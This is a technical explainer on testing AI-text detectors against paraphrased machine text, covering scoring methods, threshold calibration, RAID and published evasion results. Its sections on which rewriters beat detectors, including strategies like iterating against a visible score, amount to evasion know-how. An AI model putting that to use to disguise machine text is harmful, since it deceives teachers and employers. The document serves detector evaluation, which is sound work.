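# Testing AI-Text Detectors with Rewrites That Keep the Meaning

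## What a detector reports and what a rewrite test asks

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a piece of text. Teachers use detectors on essays, employers on job applications, and researchers on large collections of web pages. The simplest way to evaluate a detector is with a clean benchmark, a test set in which the machine text appears just as the model produced it. In a rewrite test, which is harder for the detector, the tester takes machine text that the detector flags, rewords it without changing its meaning, and measures how much of it the detector still flags.

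Testing by paraphrase goes back to March 2023. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and passed machine text through it once. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, DetectGPT, a prominent detector at the time, caught 70.3% of the original GPT-2 XL texts and 4.6% of the most heavily paraphrased versions. In the same month, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, also found that paraphrasing weakened detectors. They later extended their tests to several rounds of paraphrasing, and derived a mathematical bound on how well any detector can do.

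### How detectors arrive at a score

Many detectors measure how predictable a text's words are. A language model works through the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives every possible next token a probability. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the candidates after the word "President" include "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. The log-likelihood detector takes the logarithm of the probability given to each token that actually came next and averages the results. A high average means the text is predictable, which counts as machine-like. According to *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), this is because a model tends to choose words that are statistically likely in context, while a person chooses words to express a meaning.

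A detector that measures only how predictable a text is can mistake AI writing for human writing. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, "capybara" and "astrophysics" in one sentence look very surprising, so a plain predictability score makes the text look human. Two detectors that testers still use in 2026 address this problem by comparing the actual words with what a model would have predicted at the same positions.

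Fast-DetectGPT holds the text fixed and draws alternative tokens at each position from the model's own predictions, 10,000 of them by default. It then computes

score = (log-probability of the actual text − average log-probability of the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives.

A score of 3 means the actual wording is three standard deviations more probable than the average random draw. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, machine text typically scored around 3 and human text close to 0.

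Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity (the negative of the average log-likelihood, which measures how unexpected the text is) by the cross-perplexity, which measures how unexpected one model's predictions are under the other. A strange topic raises both numbers, so its effect on the ratio largely cancels out. A low score indicates machine text, and the capybara text scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) convert the scores of all nine detectors they test so that higher always means more machine-like. The definitions below follow the same convention.

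What such a method catches depends partly on the language model it runs on. In Shill and Nandi's test, with 1% of human texts wrongly flagged, Fast-DetectGPT caught 38% of machine texts when it ran on the small GPT-2 and 69% when it ran on GPT-Neo, a model about twenty times larger. *SPADE* (2026) runs both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on three pairs of models. Anyone who reports a result for Binoculars should therefore say which pair of models they used.

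To build a trained classifier, by contrast, developers collect texts with known authorship, label them human or machine, and adjust a neural network until it can tell the two apart. The network usually outputs a probability that the text is machine-written. Many of these classifiers start from RoBERTa, a fairly small language model. *TH-Bench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists two well-known ones: OpenAI's detector, trained on GPT-2 output, and the ChatGPT Detector, trained on a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. RADAR is also a RoBERTa model, but its developers trained it in competition with a paraphraser, so its training included reworded text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) runs RADAR with its official settings, which limit the input to the first 512 tokens, a little under 400 English words, so changes later in a long essay cannot affect the score.

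Companies that sell detectors mostly keep the details private, though Pangram has published some. Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram, describe in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) a classifier that learns from human documents and from machine-written "mirrors" of them. *DAMAGE* (2025) explains that a mirror matches the original in topic and length. For a restaurant review, the developers ask a model for another review of the same restaurant with the same star rating. *GPTZero* (2026), by Adam, Cui and colleagues, is the makers' own account of a rival product. According to *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), GPTZero in 2024 returned three probabilities, for text written entirely by AI, entirely by humans, or by both. The exported results that Emi and Spero used contained only the three labels. With only labels, a tester cannot adjust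 the threshold and has to decide whether "mixed" counts as flagged.

Two other methods work only on text from language models whose operators take part. With a watermark, the developer makes the model favour tokens on a "green" list, which changes with the preceding token, and the detector counts how many green tokens a text contains. With lookup, the provider stores every output and checks whether a new text is similar in meaning to any of them.

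### Score, threshold and the two error rates

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten texts, five from a language model and five from people. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Written by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | model | 0.96 |
| B | model | 0.88 |
| C | model | 0.81 |
| D | person | 0.70 |
| E | model | 0.62 |
| F | person | 0.44 |
| G | model | 0.35 |
| H | person | 0.30 |
| I | person | 0.18 |
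| J | person | 0.07 |

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. At a threshold of 0.75, the detector flags A, B and C. The catch rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, here 0 of 5. If the threshold drops to 0.60, the detector also flags E, which raises the catch rate to 80%, and D, which raises the false alarm rate to 20%. Papers call the catch rate the true positive rate (TPR) or recall, and the false alarm rate the false positive rate (FPR). "TPR at 1% FPR" is the catch rate at a threshold that flags one human-written text in a hundred.

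A catch rate without its false alarm rate is worthless, since a detector that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. *CrisisFake* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn AI text gets a higher score than a randomly drawn human text. The table has 25 pairs of one AI text and one human text. The AI text scores higher in 22 of them (the exceptions are E and G against D, and G against F), so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. A tie counts as half. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5.

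AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can hide a failure among the highest scores, which are the ones that lead to accusations. Suppose D, a human text, scored 0.98 instead. The AUROC would fall only to 0.76. But a threshold that flags none of the five human writers would have to be at least 0.98, and no machine text scores that high, so the catch rate with no false alarms would be zero. Real detectors have this problem too. *ARB* (2026) warns that a detector can keep a non-trivial AUROC while catching almost nothing at a low false alarm rate, so it puts the catch rate at 1% false alarms first. Krishna and colleagues had already fixed the false alarm rate at 1% in 2023, and they thought even that was probably too high for real use.

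### Why the score moves when the content does not

The statistics above depend on the words a text uses to make a claim, not directly on the claim or whether it is true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a language model gives "important" a probability of 0.40 in a twenty-token sentence and would give "weighty" 0.01 in the same place. Replacing "important" with "weighty" lowers the natural logarithm of the probability at that position from about −0.9 to −4.6. If the probabilities of the other nineteen tokens stay the same, the sentence's average log-likelihood falls by about 0.18, though the reader learns nothing new. In practice the later probabilities also change, because each one depends on the words before it.

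Trained classifiers have no such formula to inspect, but the way Pangram's developers train theirs gives a good idea of what it can learn. If every human review is paired with a machine-written one of the same length and rating about the same restaurant, the classifier can't use the topic to tell them apart. Emi and Spero say that it picks up patterns of speech and voice instead. A rewriter can change voice too, but swapping single words may not be enough.

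Shill and Nandi's results fit this. They replaced about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms, and at 1% false alarms the catch rate of Binoculars fell from 74% to 30%. RADAR's AUROC hardly changed, and they describe the trained classifiers as nearly unaffected. That slightly overstates RADAR's robustness, because its catch rate fell by a third, from 24% to 16%.

Rewording doesn't always make text look more human, because a paraphrasing model leaves its own patterns in the output. When Shill and Nandi passed machine text through DIPPER, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 74% to 68%. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) also reports that rewriting with a Mistral model often strengthened the machine signal. It attributes this to a more varied vocabulary, which would be expected to weaken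 the signal if the signal depended only on predictability. Both the size and the direction of the change therefore have to be measured.

Rewording also weakens watermarks, because each replaced token may be a green one. Lookup is the exception because it compares meanings. In Krishna and colleagues' 2023 experiments, it still detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### The test in five steps

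1. Calibrate the detector: use human-written texts to set a threshold with a known, low false alarm rate, and then leave it alone.
2. Score a set of machine-written texts and select the ones that the detector flags.
3. Rewrite each selected text in other words.
4. Compare each rewrite with its source and discard those that no longer say the same thing.
5. Score the remaining rewrites, the valid ones, and work out what share of them is still above the threshold.

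In the table, with the threshold at 0.75, the tester would select A, B and C. If their rewrites score 0.90, 0.58 and 0.79, two of the three are still above the threshold, so the catch rate on rewrites is 67%. The catch rate on the originals is 100% only because the tester picked texts that the detector had flagged. If the rewrite of B turns out to have dropped half the argument, the tester excludes it, and the result becomes two of two.

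The swing is so large because there are few texts, but it shows why the fourth step is needed. When the detector misses a text that has lost its original content, the tester learns nothing about rewording. This problem arises with lookup in the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). Five rounds of paraphrasing had cut the accuracy of lookup by 75%, but it was unclear whether the matching had failed or the texts' meaning had changed.

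A benchmark of unedited machine text cannot show how much a detector's success depends on the model's exact wording. Two detectors can perform equally well on such text but differ once someone has edited it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares Binoculars with an open Pangram model. On fully machine-written texts from RAID, a large public benchmark, both catch about 72%. On text that people wrote together with a language model, the Pangram model catches 94% and Binoculars 34%, a gap that could not be predicted from their RAID results. Part of this gap may come from different false alarm rates, because each detector ran at its default threshold. Co-written text is also not the same as a rewrite.

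## Fixing the threshold and choosing the texts

The tester sets the threshold using only human-written text, because machine text doesn't affect the false alarm rate. If the tester then keeps the threshold fixed and runs the same machine texts through the detector before and after rewriting, any change in the catch rate comes from the rewriting.

Some published tests instead choose a new threshold for each condition. DetectRL, a benchmark from 2024, uses Youden's J, which picks the threshold with the largest gap between catch rate and false alarm rate on the texts being evaluated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector with a threshold of 0.75 catches 90% of unaltered machine texts and flags 2% of human ones. Rewriting the machine texts lowers their scores, so at 0.75 the detector catches only 50% of them. At 0.55 it would catch 80% of the rewrites and flag 15% of human texts. Youden's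 rule moves the threshold to 0.55 because the gap there is 65 percentage points, compared with 48 at 0.75. Rewriting cut the catch rate from 90% to 50% at the original threshold, but the new threshold makes the drop look like one from 90% to 80%, and it adds 13 false alarms per hundred human texts.

DetectRL reports only AUROC and F1 (a kind of average of the catch rate and the share of flags that are correct). As Shill and Nandi point out, it therefore cannot show a change in false alarms. Refitting the threshold is also unrealistic, because a teacher does not know which essays someone has reworded and so cannot apply a special threshold to them.

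### Calibration step by step

Shill and Nandi document one calibration, for Binoculars, in full:

1. They took 1,440 unaltered human texts from RAID and split them into two halves of 720.
2. They scored the first half and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, the value that 1% of the scores exceed. It came to −0.869 on their reversed scale, or a ratio of 0.869 on the original one.
3. They scored the second half. Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 texts, or 0.8%, against a target of 1%.
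4. They scored 720 machine texts with the same threshold. Binoculars flagged 531 of them, or 74%.

About 1% of the first half scores above the threshold by construction, so the second half is needed to reveal a mistake. Averaged over all nine detectors, the false alarm rate on the second half was 1.1% for texts from RAID and 0.9% for texts from DetectRL.

The human texts must be written by people, which nobody can guarantee for text published online since 2022. For this reason, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, a study of AI detection in mathematical papers, calibrated on about 350,000 passages from papers of 2018 to 2020. A few mislabelled texts can greatly distort a strict threshold. If ten of 1,000 "human" texts came from a language model and received the ten highest scores, they would push the threshold up into the range of machine scores, and the detector would look much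 weaker than it is. Mislabelling can also be far more common. Shill and Nandi found machine text in 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human in one of DetectRL's prepared evaluation sets, so they went back to the raw corpus.

They also have to be the same kind of text as the test material. Pangram 4, a later version of Pangram's classifier, returns labels as well as a score. Huang and colleagues tested it on mathematical proofs by leading models, given as LaTeX, the source code in which mathematicians typeset their papers. Going by the labels, it caught 36% of the proofs, counting "mixed" as flagged. When they instead set a threshold on the score that flagged 0.1% of human passages, it caught 88%. On text extracted from PDF files, the catch rate rose from 32% to 66%. Much of the apparent weakness on proofs came from where the company had put its cutoff, which a tester who relied on the labels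 would have mistaken for a weakness in the scores.

### How far off the threshold can be

A threshold set from a sample of human texts only approximates the intended false alarm rate. Suppose a tester wants a rate of 1%, so they score 1,000 human texts and use the tenth-highest score as the threshold. The true rate over all human texts of that kind depends on which 1,000 were sampled.

The likely size of this error can be calculated. If the sample is random and there are no ties, the share of all human texts that score higher than any given text in the sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The true false alarm rate is this share for the text at the threshold, so it is the tenth-smallest of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 and follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution. Its mean is 10/1,001, or about 1%, and 95% of the time it lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. So one tester's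 threshold may flag three times as many human texts as another's, even if both testers followed the same procedure.

In general, the *k*-th highest of *n* scores gives a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. For a target of 1%:

| Human texts | Threshold | True false alarm rate, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 500 | 5th highest | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% |
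| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Stricter false-alarm targets require more human-written text. At a target of 0.1%, a pool of 350,000 passages, like the one Huang and colleagues used, puts the true rate between about 0.09% and 0.11%. For Pangram 4, they could afford to score only 3,000 human-written passages. If they used the third-highest score as the threshold, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.24%. This error alone can't explain the rise from 36% to 88%, but it makes the 88% much less certain than the figures for the detectors they trained themselves.

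Checking the threshold on other human texts is also subject to sampling error. Six flags in 720 texts are consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.8%. The check will catch a serious mistake, such as a reversed sign or a mislabelled file, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 0.8% from one of 1.2%.

Error in the threshold doesn't invalidate a comparison between originals and rewrites, because the same threshold applies to both, whatever its true false alarm rate. It does affect the claim that a catch rate holds "at 1% false alarms", and comparisons between detectors, since each detector's threshold has its own error. Shill and Nandi include this error in their confidence intervals with a bootstrap, redrawing the texts at random 1,000 times and recomputing the threshold each time. This differs from refitting the threshold for each condition, because in every round it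 still comes only from unaltered human text.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a general method for turning scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, apply it to AI-text detectors. The tester chooses a maximum false alarm rate α, sorts the scores of *n* human texts from lowest to highest, and uses as the threshold the score at position

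(*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 1,000 texts and α = 1%, this is 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st score from the bottom, or the tenth from the top, as in the previous example. With fewer than 99 texts, the formula gives a position past the end of the list, so no threshold can guarantee the 1% limit.

The method adds a proof that the detector will flag a new human text with probability at most α, if the text comes from the same distribution as the calibration texts. The proof holds for any detector, whatever the distribution of its scores. But this probability is an average over all the calibration samples that the tester might have drawn. Zhu and colleagues present it as a ceiling on the share of future human texts that the detector will flag, which is too strong, because a single threshold can easily have a true false alarm rate of 1.5%. A tester who wants a ceiling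 for the particular threshold in use can choose a stricter threshold. With 1,000 calibration texts, a threshold set at the fifth-highest score has a true false alarm rate of 1% or less about 97% of the time, but the detector then catches fewer AI texts.

Zhu and colleagues also set separate thresholds for texts of different lengths, because longer texts tended to get higher scores from their detectors. A single threshold must be high enough to avoid flagging long human texts, so the detector misses short machine texts. On their own dataset, at a 1% false alarm rate, separate thresholds raised the catch rate of Binoculars from 81% to 86% and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 64% to 73%. However, each length range needs its own human texts. Dividing 5,000 human texts into ten equal groups leaves 500 per group, and the table above gives the resulting uncertainty.

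The guarantee also no longer holds when the new texts differ from the calibration texts. Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars on one kind of text (BBC news, paper abstracts or answers from a Reddit forum) and tested it on other material. It raised more false alarms than when they calibrated it on texts from many fields. An ordinary percentile has the same weakness, but people are unlikely to mistake it for a guarantee.

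### Why a high AUROC is not enough

The AUROC can hide a failure at low false alarm rates, although reporting it would avoid the need to fix a threshold. It is the average catch rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. The range from 0% to 1% makes up a hundredth of that average, so a detector that catches nothing in this range lowers its AUROC by at most 0.01.

Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven detectors on text from four models of that time. One detector they mention had an AUROC of 0.89 but caught less than 20% of machine texts at a false alarm rate of 1%. They do not name it there, but their results for RADAR on translations by Llama 3 fit, with an AUROC of 0.891 and a catch rate of 18%.

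Tufts and colleagues also tested detectors on peer reviews written by GPT-4o. Binoculars and a trained classifier called Detection in the Wild both had an AUROC of 0.92. At a 1% false alarm rate, however, Binoculars caught 69% of the reviews and the classifier caught none. These percentages are rough, because the study used 500 human texts per task and 100 machine texts per model, but sampling error can't explain a gap that wide. Across all detectors, tasks and models, AUROC agreed best with catch rates measured at false alarm rates between 40% and 60%, which are too high for practical use.

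### How RAID was built

A catch rate is an average over the machine texts the tester chose, so choosing them needs as much care as setting the threshold. Many testers take their texts from RAID. To build it, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected 14,971 human texts in eight domains: paper abstracts, book summaries, news articles, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and introductions to Wikipedia articles. They put each text's title into a prompt, such as a request for a recipe for a certain dish, and gave the prompt to eleven models. The models were GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, a chat version of Llama 2, and two models each from Mistral, MosaicML (the MPT models) and Cohere, one trained for chat and one not.

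They also varied the decoding strategy, the rule for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Each can be used with or without a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be chosen again, giving four strategies. The six open models ran with all four, and the five closed models, which did not offer the penalty, ran with two. Each human text therefore has 34 machine counterparts, for a total of 509,014 machine texts.

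Finally, Dugan and colleagues applied eleven alterations, which they call attacks, to every text. Including the unaltered versions, the dataset has 6,287,820 texts, over 6 million of them machine-generated. Only two of the attacks, paraphrasing with DIPPER and swapping words for synonyms, reword the text. The others change spelling, capitals, spacing, articles, digits or invisible characters. A detector's average over all the attacks is therefore a poor measure of how well it handles rewording.

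Two choices in RAID affect how its numbers compare with those of other tests. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold at 5% false alarms, more lenient than the 1% used in most tests in this field. They could not get one commercial detector, ZeroGPT, below 16.9%, perhaps because it gives many human texts the same top score. They also took their abstracts from papers from 2023 or later, so that the models could not have memorised them. By then some scientists were writing with ChatGPT, so a few of the "human" abstracts may be partly machine text. Tufts and colleagues instead used papers from 2020 or earlier.

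### Generators, subjects and lengths

The choice of model that wrote a text can affect detection more than rewriting does. When Shill and Nandi broke down the results on unaltered RAID texts by generator and decoding strategy, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT and 0.430 on MPT with sampling. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. The gap of 0.570 is about three times the largest loss that any attack caused Binoculars. For eight of the nine detectors, the gap between generators was larger than the loss under the worst attack. The 720 machine texts cover 22 combinations of generator and decoding strategy, so each AUROC rests on only about 33 machine texts, but every detector did best on a greedy setting and worst on a sampled one.

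The results differ because some texts are more predictable than others. Dugan and colleagues used a Llama model to measure perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. The average was 9.1 for human text, 3.4 for ChatGPT and 14.0 for MPT. A detector that looks for unusually predictable text will struggle with a model whose output is less predictable than human writing. A repetition penalty has a similar effect and reduced catch rates by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 produced with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral produced with sampling and the penalty.

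A text's subject can have just as large an effect. In RAID, RADAR caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but 0.4% of its film reviews. If a tester took half of the texts from each group, the average detection rate would be about 50%, far from the rate for either.

Short texts cause a different problem, because a threshold set on full-length texts may not suit them. Shill and Nandi cut some of their texts to 50 words and kept the thresholds they had set on full-length human text. Binoculars was stable. Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate fell from 72% to 32%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 1%. RADAR's catch rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. RADAR gives shorter texts higher scores, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found for their detectors, so the tester has to measure the effect of length for each detector. The remedy is to calibrate on human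 texts of the same length as the test texts. The tester should also check the length of the rewrites, because a rewriter that shortens everything could change the scores through length alone.

RAID does not control for length. Its human texts average 379 tokens and its GPT-3 texts average 186. Tufts and colleagues deliberately chose long human texts, which they expected to be easier to recognise as human, so their catch rates may be higher than detectors would achieve on short essays. In their length comparison, Shill and Nandi cut the human and machine texts to equal lengths.

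Formatting can also reveal that a text is machine-written. Some machine texts in DetectRL open with the kind of chatty introduction an assistant adds before its answer, and none of the human texts do. A tester should remove these introductions before scoring, because the detector may otherwise identify machine texts by them rather than by the rest of the writing.

### Old test texts and new models

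RAID contains texts generated in November 2023, and DetectRL uses models from the same period. A test that relies on either in 2026 measures how well a detector catches text from models that few people still use. Shill and Nandi acknowledge that newer generators may change their absolute numbers, and there is now evidence that the change can be large.

In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to fifteen models released between 2023 and 2026, then asked each model to judge whether the resulting texts were human or machine. Text from the 2026 models was generally harder to identify. Averaged over all the judges, F1 was 74% for text by Llama 3.3 and 64% for text by Claude Opus 4.7. The new text is still detectable, since the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an average F1 of 99%. These judges are general-purpose models that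 answer "human" or "machine" without a score, so nobody can set them to a fixed false alarm rate, and their results don't apply directly to ordinary detectors.

Results for ordinary detectors support the same conclusion. In Huang and colleagues' tests on mathematical papers, with LaTeX input and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 15% of prose passages by ten open models and 1% of those by five leading commercial ones. Binoculars caught 10% and 0.2%, respectively. Huang and colleagues' own classifier, trained on text from recent models, caught about 95% of both. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for student essays. Detectors trained on text from other models generally performed poorly on GPT-5 and o4-mini, but a detector trained on text from all the GPT models in the study did very well on each.

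A catch rate measured on 2023 text therefore can't replace one measured on current text, and the ranking of detectors may also change. Binoculars easily beat the trained classifiers in Shill and Nandi's test, yet it almost completely failed on the leading models' mathematical prose. The tester should generate new texts with the models that people actually use, at the settings they use. For most users that means sampling, and testing with greedy decoding instead would overstate the catch rate. Yuan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 1.0 for every model because that was the most common default. A smaller set of RAID texts is still useful for comparison with earlier studies.

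Testers should also save the texts with the exact model version and date, because companies withdraw models. Dugan and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that was no longer available two months later, by January 2024.

### Starting from flagged text

The tester passes only flagged texts to the rewriter because an unflagged text has no flag for rewording to remove. Binoculars missed 189 of the 720 unaltered machine texts in Shill and Nandi's sample. If a tester rewrote those too and Binoculars missed them again, a reader could wrongly credit the rewriter with 189 successes.

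But the tester must also record what share of the texts the detector flagged before rewriting, because the final catch rate can't be interpreted without it. On the same 720 texts, at the same false alarm rate, RADAR flagged only 24%. If it still flagged nearly all of those after rewriting, it would look more robust than Binoculars, even though it had missed three quarters of the machine text before any rewriting. The texts a weak detector flags may also be the most obvious ones and so the hardest to disguise.

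Selection also changes the mix of texts. At RAID's threshold of 5% false alarms, Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and 45% of those by the MPT model without chat training. If a tester starts with 100 texts from each, about 100 and 45 remain, so ChatGPT's texts carry more weight in the result. The tester should record the flagged share separately for each generator, subject and length. Different detectors will also flag different sets of texts. Testing only the texts that all of them flagged gives every detector the same set, but leaves only the texts that are easiest to detect.

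Testing only flagged texts also creates a subtler bias near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and two machine texts score 0.77 and 0.73. A rewriter that randomly moves scores up or down by a few hundredths will sometimes push the first text below the threshold and sometimes lift the second above it. A test that starts from flagged texts counts only the first kind of change, so the rewriter appears to help evasion even when it has no overall effect. To measure this bias, the tester can keep every text's original score, rewrite a random sample of the unflagged texts as well, and report those results separately.

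The flagged share also determines how much text to generate. To get 500 flagged texts, a tester needs about 680 machine texts for a detector that flags 74% of them, and almost 2,100 for one that flags 24%.

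## Producing the rewrites

The tester starts with machine-written texts that the detector flags and has a model, a commercial tool or a person reword them. The same detector can still flag most of the texts after one pass through a general paraphraser but miss most of them after a program replaces a fifth of the words with synonyms. The share of rewrites that a detector catches therefore applies only to the rewriter that produced them.

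### What makes a rewriter strong

Four choices determine how hard a rewriter's output is for the detector to classify. Each corresponds to a situation that people who rely on detectors face.

| Choice | Weaker rewriter | Stronger rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Does it see the detector's score? | No. The university keeps its detector to itself, so the student submits blind. | Yes. The student can run drafts through the same detector before submitting. |
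| How many attempts does it get? | One. The user accepts the first version. | Many. The user asks for new versions and keeps the one with the lowest score. |
| How far may it depart from the wording? | A few words per sentence, as in light copy-editing. | Every sentence, as when someone retells a text in their own words. |
| Has the detector trained on its output? | Yes. The tool is popular, and the detector's makers have collected its rewrites. | No. The tool is new, or the makers have never tried it. |

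Extra rewrites help mainly when the writer can see the detector's score. The writer can then keep the lowest-scoring rewrite, and each attempt raises the chance that at least one falls below the threshold. Without the score, someone who makes ten rewrites can't tell which ones the detector would miss.

A second attempt starts again from the original text, whereas a second pass rewords the output of the first. Any change of meaning in the first pass therefore carries over into the second.

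In *Stumbling Blocks*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) call the amount an attack changes a text its budget. For small edits, they count the characters that differ between the original and the rewrite. For paraphrases, where nearly every character may differ, they use BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. By their standard, a strong attack hurts detection a lot while changing the text only a little. Larger changes don't always hurt detection more. In Shill and Nandi's data, texts with synonyms swapped in were closer to their originals than DIPPER's paraphrases were, with an average similarity of 0.92 compared with 0.87, yet the synonym swaps hurt Binoculars' detection far more.

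People can reword a text without meaning to deceive anyone. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, points out that templates and length requirements also change a text. The tester should decide at the start whether the rewriter represents someone who wants a smoother essay or someone who wants to beat the detector. A single rewrite made without seeing the detector's score is a fair model of the first person but far too weak for the second.

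### One pass of a general paraphraser

DIPPER is still the standard weak rewriter. Shill and Nandi ran nine detectors on RAID's DIPPER and synonym versions. The catch rates below use thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, DIPPER | Catch rate, original | Catch rate, DIPPER | Catch rate, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 30% |
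| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% | 23% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 38% | 26% | 11% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 23% | 7% | 9% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| ChatGPT Detector | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 17% |

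The log-rank detector works like log-likelihood but uses each word's rank in the model's list of candidates. Lastde treats the sequence of token probabilities as a time series.

After one pass of DIPPER, all nine detectors caught fewer machine texts, but the AUROC of five of them rose. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose five human texts score 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, five machine texts score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20, and the detector flags any text scoring above 0.75. It catches three of the five machine texts, and its AUROC is 18/25, or 0.72. Now suppose paraphrasing brings the machine scores closer together, to 0.78, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65. Every machine text now scores higher than every human text, so the AUROC rises to 1. But only one machine text is still above the threshold, so the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Shill and Nandi did find that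 DIPPER made the machine scores more uniform.

Binoculars' catch rate fell by a small and uncertain amount, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 13 percentage points. The older methods' catch rates fell much more, and log-likelihood's fell by over two thirds.

These are also net changes over all machine texts, including those the detector missed at first. Binoculars flagged 531 of the 720 originals and about 490 of the paraphrases. If, say, 60 of those paraphrases came from originals it had missed, then only 430 of the 531 flagged texts, or 81%, would still be flagged after paraphrasing. A test that starts from flagged texts would measure that 19% loss, while the table shows a drop of only six percentage points. Such published figures therefore can't replace the result of a rewrite test, even with the same detector and the same rewriter.

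TH-Bench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, reports similar results for Binoculars. It covers six datasets of essays, stories, news and academic text. After one DIPPER pass, the AUROC of Binoculars was level or higher on five of them. On science texts, for example, it rose from 0.861 to 0.894. It fell only on stories, from 0.984 to 0.967. The AUROC of OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector rose on all six. But TH-Bench mainly reports AUROC, so its results could easily fail to show a drop in the catch rate like the one Shill and Nandi measured.

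A trained classifier also did badly on paraphrased humanities texts in TH-Bench. Zheng and colleagues trained a small BERT model, a relative of RoBERTa, on texts from the same datasets they tested it on. It was the best detector on unaltered text, with an AUROC of 0.961 on humanities texts, but one DIPPER pass cut this to 0.724. On essays, the same kind of classifier fell only from 0.999 to 0.991. A classifier can be nearly perfect on text like its training data because it has learned patterns specific to a few models, and a paraphraser can remove those patterns.

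Ordinary users today are more likely to ask a chatbot to reword a text than to run DIPPER. The closest thing in TH-Bench is a rewriter based on GPT-4o-mini, which made little difference to Binoculars' AUROC: it went from 0.986 to 0.998 on essays and from 0.885 to 0.870 on humanities texts. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, so testers should repeat this with whichever assistants people are using at the time.

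A single paraphrasing pass can weaken watermark detection more than other kinds of detection. *DAMAGE* tested SynthID, Google's watermark, on 1,000 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each. At a 1% false alarm rate, the watermark detector caught 66.5% of the originals but only 1.5% of the DIPPER paraphrases. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that a different watermark kept 97% of its AUROC under paraphrasing. The two results are hard to compare because they involve different watermarks, paraphrasers and measures, but one watermark surviving paraphrasing doesn't mean another will.

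### Why a paraphraser can leave a signature

A paraphrasing model is itself a language model, so even though the wording changes, the detector still receives text that a language model assigned high probability.

This may explain the more uniform scores. Paraphrasing would make the unpredictable text of RAID's older models more predictable and raise its score, and it could easily make ChatGPT's very predictable text less predictable and lower its score. Both would end up with scores typical of DIPPER's output.

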